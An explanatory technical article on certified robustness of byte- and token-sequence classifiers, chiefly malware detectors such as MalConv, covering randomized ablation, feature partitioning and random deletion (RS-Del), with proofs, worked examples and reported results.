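# Certified robustness to sparse edits and deletions in byte and token sequences

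## What a guarantee against byte and token edits says

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated set can alter the label. Most of the research deals with images, where the change is a little noise spread over the pixels. In files and text, an attacker can instead make sparse edits, which overwrite, insert or remove a limited number of bytes in a program, or of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and leave the rest unchanged. The classifiers at risk include malware detectors, which label a program malicious or benign, text classifiers, and the filters that screen prompts to language models.

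Researchers are interested in proofs because defences without them tend not to last. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish empirical defences, which seem to withstand known attacks, from certified ones, which provably withstand every attack of a certain kind. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that attackers broke six of the nine empirical defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference months before it took place.

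### Two ways to count edits

Take the six bytes 4D 5A 90 00 03 7F, written in hexadecimal, and insert the byte 41 at the front. A model with a fixed input length fills up the shorter version with a padding symbol, so the two line up like this:

```
original   4D  5A  90  00  03  7F  pad
edited     41  4D  5A  90  00  03  7F
```

No column matches, so the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, is 7, the maximum. Edit distance, in this form also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Between the two unpadded strings it is 1. In a real program, one byte inserted near the start shifts everything after it, and the only positions that still match are those where neighbouring bytes are equal, such as in long runs of zeros. Requiring the length to stay the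 same does not help, because an attacker can insert one byte at the front and delete another at the end, which takes two edits and still misaligns nearly the whole file.

For sequences of equal length, edit distance never exceeds Hamming distance, because substituting every differing element turns one sequence into the other. A guarantee against any r edits therefore also covers any r substitutions. The converse is false, as the example shows.

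The distances used in image research do not suit byte and token sequences. They measure how much each pixel value changes, but a byte is a category, so adding 0.07 to it does not produce a valid byte. They also require both inputs to have the same length.

Researchers sometimes restrict the permitted operations, for example to insertions, and the distance then counts only those. They can also change the unit. Huang and colleagues allow the elements of the sequence to be whole machine instructions, so one edit may alter several bytes. A radius is hard to interpret unless its operations and unit are stated.

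### Certificate, radius and accuracy

Let f be a classifier and x an input. A certificate of radius r is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every sequence x′ within distance r of x. The certified radius of x is the largest number of edits for which the method provides such a proof. This radius is specific to each input, so two files from the same folder may have certified radii of 0 and 400.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Certified accuracy at r is the share that it labels correctly and certifies at radius r or more. Suppose a detector labels 960 of 1,000 files correctly, and 700 of those have a certified radius of at least 100 bytes. Its clean accuracy is 96% and its certified accuracy at 100 bytes is 70%. Those 700 files keep their correct label under any attack that makes up to 100 edits per file, so certified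 accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks. The other 260 correctly labelled files may or may not be vulnerable. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, assign no radius to a misclassified input, so it doesn't count towards certified accuracy even if edits would not change its label.

### Why nobody checks every variant

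Running the classifier on every file within the radius would prove stability, but the number of files grows too quickly with the radius for this to be practical. For a file of 10,000 bytes, one substitution allows 2.55 million variants (10,000 positions times 255 other byte values), and two substitutions allow more than three trillion. Substituting every byte in a fixed set of 128 positions gives 255^128 files, or more than 10^308. Including other choices of positions and insertions, Huang and colleagues put the total for 128 edits to a 10 KB file above 10^606. Their sampling method runs the classifier only thousands of times.

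A proof must therefore cover all the variants at once. Cohen and colleagues divide the available methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a label-changing perturbation exists within the radius; as of 2019, no such method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. A conservative method either certifies that no such perturbation exists or gives no certificate, and it may give none even when the input is safe. Certificates from vote counting are conservative, so a certified radius of 50 does not imply that some attack succeeds with 51 edits.

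### Voting over reduced copies

These methods use a large network to classify many altered copies of an input and take a vote, instead of analysing the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues do this for images under the name randomized smoothing. They add random noise to the image many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most frequent label. For bytes and tokens, each copy leaves out part of the input instead of adding noise.

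1. Make many reduced copies of the input. Ablation replaces elements with a mask symbol, which keeps positions and length. Deletion removes elements and closes the gaps. A third option is to cut the file into chunks, runs of consecutive bytes.
2. Label each copy with the base classifier, an ordinary model that has usually had its training on reduced copies too, because a model trained only on whole inputs tends to do badly on fragments.
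3. Return the label with the most votes. This voting procedure as a whole is the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it. The base classifier on its own remains as fragile as before.
4. Work out how many votes a given number of edits can change, and compare that with the vote margin, the winner's votes minus the runner-up's.

Suppose the defense uses masking or fixed chunks and the attacker only overwrites bytes. A copy that leaves out every overwritten byte is identical before and after the attack, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Only votes from copies that contain an overwritten byte can change. In the worst case, each of these votes moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. If the attack can affect at most T copies, the label stays the same whenever the margin is greater than 2T.

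Suppose 100 copies split 80 to 20 for "malicious", a margin of 60, and each overwritten byte appears in at most 10 copies. Two overwritten bytes affect at most 20 copies and leave a margin of at least 20. Three could affect 30 copies and produce a tie, so the certified radius is 2, or 3 if ties count as malicious.

When the copies are random, the guarantee uses probabilities instead of counts. Let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a random copy malicious, and q the probability that a random copy contains at least one overwritten element. The attack can lower p by at most q, so with two classes it cannot change the answer if p − q > 1/2. Levine and Feizi's method relies on q staying small when there are few edits and each copy keeps only a small part of the input.

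Insertions need a different argument because they shift elements that the attacker never touched. Deletion can undo this shift: removing the 41 from the seven-byte string above restores the original string, and any further deletions produce the same fragments from both. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *AdaptDel* that random deletion alone can also support certificates against insertions and substitutions because it maps sequences of different lengths onto common shorter ones. Nearby inputs therefore produce statistically similar sets of copies.

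The guarantee does not depend on the architecture of the base classifier. The bound assumes that every vote an edit can reach changes in the attacker's favor, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the full model. With stronger reduction, each edit reaches fewer copies, which enlarges the radius for a given margin. But stronger reduction also lowers accuracy because the base classifier has less information to use, and the margin shrinks once the copies contain too little to classify.

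### Exact counts and sampled votes

When a method cuts a file into a few hundred chunks, it can classify all of them and count the votes exactly, so the resulting certificate is deterministic, meaning it holds with certainty. With random deletion or random masking, exact counting is infeasible for all but tiny inputs. If each element independently stays or goes, a sequence of n elements has 2^n possible reductions, or about 10^301 for 1,000 bytes. Researchers therefore estimate the vote share from a sample.

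*RS-Del* follows Cohen and colleagues in using two samples. The first is used to pick the winning label. The second is used to compute a lower confidence bound on that label's vote share, which is at or below the true share with probability at least 1 − α, for a small error rate α fixed in advance. The second sample is drawn separately so that the same lucky draws cannot both choose the winner and inflate its share. The radius formula uses this bound in place of the unknown true share. If the bound is below the threshold for winning, normally one half, the smoothed classifier abstains.

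With α = 0.001 and a second sample of 1,000 copies, 900 votes for "malicious" give a bound of about 87%. With 520 votes the bound is about 47%, and the classifier abstains even though "malicious" won the vote. A unanimous vote gives a bound of about 99.3%, because a true share s produces 1,000 agreeing votes with probability s^1000, which drops below 0.001 once s is under that value. The sample size therefore limits the certified radius, however good the base classifier is.

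The probability 1 − α refers to the random draws, not to the attacker's chance of success. For any one file, the sampling produces an invalid certificate with probability at most α. As Levine and Feizi explain, the certificate concerns the label that the smoothed classifier would return with its exact vote shares. Anyone who later runs the classifier on the edited file has to estimate those shares from a new sample, and that run has its own small failure rate and may end in an abstention.

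### The usual detector and the usual file format

Most of the malware studies use MalConv as their base classifier. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, built it to classify a program of up to about two million bytes from its raw bytes, without running it or parsing its structure. A learned table first turns each byte into a short vector, because numerically close byte values need not have similar meanings. 128 filters then pass over the file in separate windows of 500 bytes. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file, a step called global max-pooling, and a final layer combines these 128 numbers into a score. Trained on two million programs, MalConv reached 94.0% and 90.9% balanced accuracy (which gives both classes equal weight) on two test sets. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) places it at the start of a line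 of models that has since moved on to deeper convolutional networks and Transformers.

Two features of MalConv matter for certificates. First, implementations fix a maximum input length. The one attacked in *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) cuts files off after 1 MB and pads shorter ones, so an insertion can push original content out of the model's input. Second, the pooling step ignores location, so injected bytes can influence the score from almost anywhere if they trigger a strong enough response.

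Raff and colleagues also report a discouraging result for voting over fragments. Models trained on pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often only 65 to 80% on new data. Much of a malicious program is standard code that harmless programs also contain, and a fragment of that code doesn't indicate the right label.

The programs in these studies are PE files, the Windows executable format. A PE file begins with a DOS header, kept for compatibility with older systems. Modern Windows needs only two parts of this header, the signature 4D 5A ("MZ" in text) and a four-byte pointer to the PE header, which gives the target architecture and other properties of the file. The optional header follows and, despite its name, is compulsory for programs. It contains what Windows needs to load the file into memory, including the alignment rule for where sections may start. A section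 table then lists each section's name, its place in the file and its address in memory. The sections hold the code, the data and resources such as icons, with zeros filling the gaps that the alignment rule creates. Extra data may follow the sections. Raff and colleagues observe that almost everything after the DOS header can move, provided the pointers are updated to match.

### Working programs and broken ones

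The inserted 41 in the example would break a real program, because it displaces the signature 4D 5A and Windows would not run the file. An attacker needs malware that evades the detector and still works, and Demetrio and colleagues describe two ways to get it. The attacker can edit only places that do not affect execution, such as by appending bytes at the end, or can make more invasive changes and test the variants in an emulator or similar environment, which takes far more computing time.

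The certificate ignores this constraint and covers every byte sequence within the radius, whether or not it runs. In the *RS-Del* paper, Huang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that overestimating the attacker only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary, and that the set of files that behave like the original is hard to specify, let alone analyse. The argument is sound, but the radius has to be small enough to exclude every file that changes the prediction, including files that don't run. The prediction may therefore hold for working variants well beyond the radius.

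It is less clear that the number of edits fairly measures an attacker's effort. Huang and colleagues argue that it does for attacks that make many small local changes, since each round adds to the edit distance. They concede that other attacks make millions of edits. Appending a megabyte of data to a program takes almost no effort but counts as a million insertions.

### Stable is not the same as correct

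A certificate proves that the answer does not change under the allowed edits, but that answer may be wrong. If a detector labels a piece of malware benign with a certified radius of 200, it is also guaranteed to miss every variant within 200 edits.

A constant label is also not always desirable. Huang and colleagues give the sentences "He likes cat", "He loves cat" and "He hates cat", each one word away from the others. A sentiment classifier with a certificate of radius 1 at the first sentence must give all three the same label, so at least one label is wrong. The problem is milder for malware, because flagging a program that the edits have broken does little harm. For text, it limits how large a radius anyone should want, unless the permitted edits are restricted, for example to synonyms.

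The proof also applies only to the types of edits it specifies. A certificate for 100 substitutions does not cover a single inserted byte, and a certificate for bytes appended at the end does not cover bytes overwritten in the middle.

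## Randomized ablation, which certifies against substitutions

Randomized ablation certifies only against substitutions. Levine and Feizi developed it for images, where the attacker can change a limited number of pixels to any colour. The method also works on bytes, with file positions in place of pixels, as long as the attacker doesn't change the file's length.

Let d be the number of features and k the number left visible in each copy. For each copy, the method draws k distinct positions at random and replaces the others with a mask symbol.

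The mask symbol should differ from every real value so the base classifier can tell hidden elements from visible ones. Levine and Feizi store each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and use (0, 0) as the mask, since no grey value produces that pair.

### The counting proof

The proof compares an original x with a version x′ that differs at r positions, and applies the same draw to both. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.

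1. If the k visible positions include none of the r altered ones, the two copies are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label.
2. Of the C(d, k) possible draws, C(d − r, k) avoid every altered position. All draws are equally likely, so a copy is unaffected with probability C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).
3. The other draws have a total probability of Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k). In the worst case the base classifier changes its answer on all of them, so no label's vote share can rise or fall by more than Δ.
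4. A label with vote share p on the original therefore keeps at least p − Δ. If p − Δ is above one half, the label still wins, however many classes there are.

With many classes, a label can win with less than half of the votes. Levine and Feizi give a second condition for this case, which requires the winner's share to exceed the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. This condition needs upper bounds on the shares of all other classes that hold simultaneously, which widens the error margins when the shares are estimated from samples. Their experiments use the first condition.

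The six bytes 4D 5A 90 00 03 7F have 15 possible copies that each show two bytes. If an attacker overwrites one byte, C(5, 2) = 10 copies stay the same, so Δ is 1/3. If the attacker overwrites two, only 6 copies stay the same, and Δ is 3/5. If the classifier labels all 15 copies of the original "malicious", at least 10 keep that label after one substitution, which is a majority. After two substitutions, only 6 may keep it, so the certified radius is 1.

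### A ceiling that depends on the masking rate

Written out, the ratio in step 2 is a product of r factors: (d − k)/d, then (d − k − 1)/(d − 1), and so on. In a long file, each factor is very close to the masked share of the file. If the method masks 95% of a 10,000-byte program, so that each copy shows 500 bytes, the chance that a copy contains none of r altered bytes is about 0.95^r. This is 60% for ten bytes, 51.3% for 13 and 48.8% for 14. Fourteen substitutions can therefore reach more than half of the copies, and no file can have a certified radius above 13, even if every copy votes the same way. A less decisive vote lowers the radius further:

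| Vote share of the winning label | Certified radius at 95% masking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 60% | 2 |

A sample of 1,000 unanimous votes, with its lower bound of 99.3%, still reaches 13.

At a given masking rate, the length of the file barely affects the ceiling. The ceiling is 13 bytes for both a 10 KB program and a 1 MB program, although 13 bytes is a far smaller share of the larger one. Raising the ceiling requires heavier masking. As a rule of thumb, the ceiling is a little under 0.7 divided by the visible share of the file. It is 68 bytes at 99% masking and, for a 1 MB file, 692 bytes at 99.9%. But at 99.9% masking, each copy of a 10,000-byte file would show only ten bytes.

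### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method in 2019 on three standard image collections: MNIST (small handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They used 10,000 copies to bound each vote share, with an error rate of 5%. The median certified radius is the largest number of pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

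| Dataset | Pixels shown | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 8 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 7 | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 16 | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Clean accuracy drops slightly on MNIST and by about 15 percentage points on the other two datasets. Misclassified images lower the median radius on ImageNet. Among the 61% of images that the classifier certified for the correct class, the median was 33 pixels.

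The choice of k strongly affects both accuracy and the certified radius. On MNIST, accuracy was only 32% when copies had 5 visible pixels. With 20 pixels, accuracy was 90.3% and the median radius was 3. The median radius peaked at 8 with 40 or 45 pixels, then fell to 4 at 100 pixels, although accuracy kept rising to 98.8%. The radius falls beyond the peak because the base classifier already labels most copies correctly and gains little from extra pixels, while each altered pixel appears in more copies. At 45 pixels, the largest radius the formula allows is 11, and an image needs a vote share of about 88% to reach a radius of 8.

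Levine and Feizi were surprised to find that training on random masks did not prevent memorisation. On CIFAR-10 with 75 pixels visible, the base classifier correctly labelled 99.3% of masked training images but only 74.1% of masked test images, even though the same mask almost never appeared twice in training.

A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues (2019) certified a median of 4 pixels on MNIST but only one colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet. It replaces the hidden pixels with random values instead of a mask, so the base classifier cannot distinguish them from the genuine values. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information this loses for an ImageNet-sized input, assuming that all 256 values are equally likely. When both methods show about a tenth of the original values, a masked copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the original and a randomised copy about 50,590. The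 same calculation would apply to a string of random bytes.

### In what sense the certificate is tight

Levine and Feizi's certificate has a median of 8 pixels on MNIST, but a published attack needed a median of 31 pixels against the smoothed classifier in a test on 275 images, even though abstentions counted as successes for the attack. Either the attack misses smaller changes that would work, or the certificate stops short of the true limit, and the experiment cannot determine which. Levine and Feizi call the certificate tight because its median is close to the median of 9 pixels that the same attack needs to fool an unprotected network, but this compares two different classifiers.

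Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, proved tightness in a stricter sense. Under mild conditions, no formula that uses only bounds on the base classifier's vote shares for the original input can certify a larger radius. For any number of edits above the certified radius, some base classifier fits those bounds, but its winning label loses or ties after the edits.

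In the six-byte example, an attacker could overwrite 4D and 5A. The base classifier might answer "benign" whenever a copy contains at least one of the two new values in its place, and "malicious" otherwise. The vote would then be 15 to 0 for "malicious" on the original string and 9 to 6 for "benign" on the edited string. The 15 original votes are consistent with this classifier, so they cannot support a radius of 2.

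A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the network or reducing the input differently. Huang and colleagues describe the limits of the result the same way.

Jia and colleagues also extended the certificate to guarantee that the correct label stays among the k most likely labels. The certified radius is within one edit of the best possible. On ImageNet, 69.2% of images kept their true label in the top three under any change to 5 pixels.

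For the single most likely label, they made two refinements. The first rounds the bounds, because a vote share can only be a whole multiple of 1/C(d, k), and it had a negligible effect. The second estimates the runner-up's share separately, whereas Levine and Feizi had assumed that every vote not proven to be the winner's went to the runner-up. This raised certified accuracy at 5 pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. The second refinement does not help a malware detector, which has only two classes, because every vote that the winner does not get goes to the runner-up. Huang and colleagues expected neither refinement to make a noticeable difference in their malware experiments.

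### Fixed groups and boxes instead of random masks

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) replaces the random draws with fixed groups of features that do not overlap. (ℓ0 counts the changed features.) The method, feature partition aggregation, trains a separate submodel on each group, so an altered feature can change only one vote. The certified radius is therefore half the vote margin, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the margin if a tie would go to the runner-up.

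The guarantee is deterministic because every submodel votes exactly once. It also covers an attacker who tampers with the same features in the training data, since each submodel is trained only on its own group of features. Certifying a prediction generally takes fewer than 200 model runs, compared with up to 100,000 for ablation, and was 743 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

Partitioning had a median radius of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for ablation with Jia and colleagues' refinements. Its clean accuracy at these settings was lower, at 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on MNIST, compared with 64.7% and 93.1% for ablation. When groups were chosen to match ablation's median radius of 10, partitioning was more accurate on both datasets, at 75.0% and 96.1%.

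Part of the gain in radius comes from a run-off, in which all submodels vote again between the two leading labels. Without it, the median radii were 11 and 9, and the MNIST median was lower than randomized ablation's. A run-off changes nothing when there are only two classes, so a malware detector would not get this part of the gain.

Fixed groups have no advantage in the vote counting. With 20 equal groups, each submodel uses 5% of the features, and a unanimous vote certifies at most 10 edits. Random masking that keeps the same 5% allows 13, because some masked copies contain several altered features, and the attacker gains only one vote from each copy. Partitioning probably has an advantage because its votes are better. Each submodel can specialise in one set of positions, while ablation trains a single network to handle every possible mask. The best CIFAR-10 setting used 115 submodels,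 or about nine pixels each.

Spreading each group's pixels evenly across the image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. Groups may also overlap, but finding the best possible radius is then NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, avoid voting. They prove that if a classifier withstands changes to a few pixels, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region of small volume. Conversely, a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart. Their classifier, Box-NN, therefore covers each class with boxes that specify a range of values for every pixel.

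The number of edits an attacker needs to move an image into a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges. Each edit changes this number by at most one for any box, so up to r edits cannot change the answer of a rule that chooses the nearest box if the nearest box of any other class is more than 2r edits further away. Pal and colleagues report larger certificates than earlier methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Their theory relies on numerical pixel values, but a range such as "between 40 and 90" has little meaning for bytes.

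### Masking the bytes of a program

In *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) applied ablation to MalConv. They masked each byte independently with a fixed probability, using the padding symbol as the mask, and took a majority vote over the masked copies. They tried probabilities from 10% to 50% on programs of up to 1 MB and chose 20%, which gave the highest validation accuracy. Test accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary MalConv. Classifying a file with 100 copies took 3.4 seconds instead of 0.016.

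Gibert and colleagues present the method as a practical defence and test it against attacks, but they give no certificate. The counting proof could not supply one at any of their settings, because independent masking supports a certificate only if it hides more than half of the file, and they never masked more than half. With 20% masking, a single overwritten byte is visible in 80% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 20%. With 50% masking, one byte could produce a tie. Validation accuracy was 98.1% at 20% masking and still 97.9% at 50%, so their accuracy results give no reason to stop there.

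Huang and colleagues built a certified version on MalConv as a baseline for their own method, random deletion, which certified more files at equal rates. They added the mask to the 256 byte values as an extra symbol, because Levine and Feizi's paired encoding of pixel values does not suit bytes. They also replaced the fixed k with a fixed share of the file, because 500 visible bytes are 5% of a 10,000-byte program but only 0.05% of a 1 MB one. The certificate is Levine and Feizi's, with k calculated from the length of each file. Since Δ grows with r, a binary search quickly finds the largest radius that satisfies the condition.

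This version was hard to train. At 95% masking, one of MalConv's 500-byte windows contains about 25 real bytes, and the mask symbol fills the rest. The mask symbol therefore dominated the gradients used to adjust the weights in the layer that turns bytes into vectors. Huang and colleagues capped those gradients and left at least 500 bytes of each file visible during training. The network still learned more slowly than the one trained with deletion and ended with a higher training loss.

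Each pass through the training data also took longer with masking, at 1,692 seconds against 354 for a rate of 90% and 1,788 against 329 for 99%. These timings show a slowdown of about five times, though Huang and colleagues call it an order of magnitude. A masked copy is as long as the original file, so heavier masking saves no computation. Certifying the 13,904 test files at 95% masking took 210 hours of machine time, while the unsmoothed model classified them in five minutes.

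### Why one inserted byte voids the guarantee

The proof depends on step 1: a copy that shows no altered position must be identical before and after the attack. Take again the six-byte string with 41 inserted at the front, and show positions 2 and 5 of each version:

```
original   --  5A  --  --  03  --  --
edited     --  4D  --  --  00  --  --
```

The shift changes all seven positions, so none of the 21 possible pairs of copies match. In the formula, r equals d, so C(0, 2) is zero and Δ is 1, and there is no certificate even if the vote is unanimous.

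The few positions that still match in a real program hardly help. If 30% of the positions in a 10,000-byte file match and each copy shows 500 positions, the chance that all 500 match is below 10^−261.

A certificate against substitutions can cover an insertion near the end of a program if the input is padded to a fixed length and the padding counts among the certificate's d features. For example, a byte inserted just before the program's last five bytes changes at most six positions. Huang and colleagues' version cannot cover this insertion because it compares only files of equal length.

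An insertion can void the certificate without changing the prediction. A base classifier that ignored position would vote nearly the same way on the shifted file, and MalConv's pooling step makes it partly insensitive to position. But the certificate cannot account for this because its proof assumes nothing about the base classifier.

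## Random deletion in a malware detector

RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes bytes instead of masking them. It removes each byte independently with probability p_del, the deletion rate, and passes the shortened copy to a MalConv network trained on such copies.

A program doesn't run after most of its bytes are deleted, so byte deletion only suits detectors that read files without executing them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method could also protect a detector that classifies a recorded sequence of system calls, by deleting calls instead of bytes.

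### Why deletion alone is enough

Huang and colleagues argue that the noise does not have to match the attack. A small example shows how random deletion alone covers insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Suppose the deletion rate is 90%, and the base classifier labels 95% of the copies of 4D 5A 90 00 03 7F "malicious". An attacker can make one edit at the front of this string in three ways:

- **Insert 41.** A copy of the longer string lacks the 41 with probability 90%, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original. At least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of all copies therefore stay "malicious".
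- **Overwrite 4D with 41.** Only 10% of the original's copies contain the 4D, so copies without it supply at least 85 percentage points of the "malicious" vote. The altered string produces those copies with the same probabilities, and the label keeps at least 85%.
- **Delete 4D.** Copies without the 4D again supply at least 85 points. They made up 90% of the original's copies, and they make up all copies of the shorter string, so the label keeps at least 85/90 = 94.4%.

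### The proof through the longest common subsequence

A subsequence is what remains of a sequence after deleting some elements and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of two files is the longest subsequence that both contain. Let n be the length of the original file x, n′ the length of the altered file x′, and L the length of their longest common subsequence. Let p be p_del and μ the winning label's vote share on x.

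1. Mark the L common elements in both files. If deletion removes all n − L unmarked elements of x, only marked elements remain, and x′ can produce the same copy by keeping the same ones.
2. If such a copy keeps k marked elements, x produces it with probability p^(n−k) × (1 − p)^k. For x′ the probability is p^(n′−k) × (1 − p)^k. Dividing the second by the first gives p^(n′−n), whatever k is.
3. Deletion removes every unmarked element of x with probability p^(n−L). All the other copies of x may have voted for the winning label, so the shared copies supply at least μ − 1 + p^(n−L) of its vote.
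4. On x′, the shared copies therefore supply at least p^(n′−n) × (μ − 1 + p^(n−L)). Other copies of x′ could add to this, but the proof assumes that none of them votes for the label.

After r substitutions the length is unchanged and L is at least n − r, so the label keeps at least

μ − 1 + p^r.

Proofs for randomized smoothing normally use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result that identifies the worst possible base classifier exactly. Applying it requires ranking all copies by how much more likely one input is to produce them than the other. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues explain that this ranking is intractable for deletion because many different deletions can produce the same copy. The proof above pairs up deletions, so it needs no ranking.

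This makes the bound somewhat loose. Suppose the string 00 01 00 01 becomes 00 00 00 01 when its second byte is overwritten. The proof marks the three untouched bytes and treats the label of the copy 00 00 made from the first two bytes as unknown, because that copy contains the altered byte. But the original string also produces 00 00, from its first and third bytes, and the base classifier must give both copies the same label.

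### From vote share to radius

A substitution does the most damage per edit, because it removes an original element and adds a foreign one but counts only once. An attacker who can mix all three operations therefore does best, in the worst case that the proof allows, with r substitutions. The label is safe as long as μ − 1 + p^r is at least ν, the vote share a label needs to win. With two classes and a simple majority, ν is one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

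r = floor( log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del )

The same formula applies to every attacker who can substitute, with or without the other operations. The guarantee is larger if the attacker cannot:

- **Insertions only.** Here n′ = n + r and L = n, so the label keeps at least μ × p^r. The radius is floor( log(ν/μ) / log p_del ). It also holds for an attacker who mixes insertions with deletions.
- **Deletions only.** Here n′ and L are both n − r, so the label keeps at least 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r. The radius is floor( log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p_del ).

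At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the formulas give these radii:

| Vote share of the winning label | Any edits | Insertions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 137 | 138 | 1,297 |
| 99% | 134 | 136 | 780 |
| 90% | 101 | 117 | 321 |
| 80% | 71 | 93 | 182 |
| 60% | 21 | 36 | 44 |

Barring the attacker from substituting bytes barely strengthens the guarantee when the vote is decisive. Barring insertions as well strengthens it a great deal, because random deletion can produce any copy of a shortened file from the original too. If every possible copy of the original received the same label, so would every possible copy of any shortened version, however much was missing.

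### Which way the edits count

The insertion and deletion radii in the *RS-Del* paper are easy to confuse. In the main text, Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so a byte the attacker inserted counts as a deletion. The row marked "del" in their list of radii therefore covers an attacker who only inserts, and the row marked "ins" covers one who only deletes. Their appendix on the attacker's capabilities counts edits in the opposite direction, from the original to the altered file.

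Taking the "ins" row at face value could seriously overstate the guarantee. With a vote share of 99.93% and 99.5% deletion, the row appears to show safety against 1,297 appended bytes, but the proof covers only 138. The other rows can be read in either direction because their formulas are the same both ways.

The labels make sense if the certified input is the file that reaches the detector, which somebody may already have altered. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) take this view in *CERT-ED*, which extends the method to text and to more than two classes. They certify the received text and ask whether the unknown original would have been classified the same way. If an attacker deleted words, the received text is shorter than the original, and the "del" formula applies. The malware experiments certify clean test files, so there the two labels have to be swapped. *AdaptDel*, which lets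 the deletion rate depend on the length of the input, avoids the problem because Huang and colleagues count edits from the certified input to its neighbour and mark the direction with an arrow.

### A ceiling of 138 bytes

Like masking, random deletion limits the certified radius against arbitrary edits. With μ = 1 and p_del = 99.5%, the formula gives log(0.5)/log(0.995) = 138.3, so no file can have a radius above 138 bytes.

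Sampling reduces the certified radius by one more byte. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to pick the label and another 4,000 to bound its vote share, with an error rate of 5%. If all 4,000 agree, the lower bound is the share s for which s^4000 = 0.05, which is 99.925%. The formula then gives log(0.50075)/log(0.995) = 137.98, which rounds down to 137. About 4,230 unanimous votes would have been enough for 138. An error rate of 5% is lenient for a security guarantee, but tightening it to 0.1% would leave the radius for these files at 137, because 4,000 unanimous votes would still give 137.6.

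The ceiling also limits what share of a file the method can certify. It equals ln 2 / (−ln p), and −ln p is always a little larger than 1 − p, the chance that a byte survives. The radius is therefore at most 0.693/(1 − p). A file of n bytes keeps n(1 − p) of them on average, so n cancels when one multiplies the two quantities:

(certified share of the file) × (expected bytes kept per copy) ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

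Robustness to changes in 1% of a file can be certified only if each copy keeps at most 69 bytes on average after random deletion. For changes in 10% of the file, the limit is about seven bytes. Practically the same limits apply to masking.

### Results on two collections of programs

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of PE files, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. For Sleipnir2, they took malware from VirusShare, a public repository, and benign programs from a Windows 7 machine on which they had installed more than 300 software packages. The Sleipnir2 test set has 13,904 files, about half of them malicious. VTFeed consists of files submitted to VirusTotal, a commercial scanning service, during two weeks of 2020. It labels a file malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and excludes files flagged by 1 to 39 products.

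They tuned each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the benign test files. Radii refer to arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions.

| Collection | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) | Median share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 | 0.0052% |
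| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 0.0122% |

The median certified radius is almost always at the ceiling set by the deletion rate, which means the typical file gets a nearly unanimous vote. Certified accuracy is more informative because the median also counts misclassified files. At 99.5% deletion, 91% of the Sleipnir2 files had a correct label that no set of 128 edits could change.

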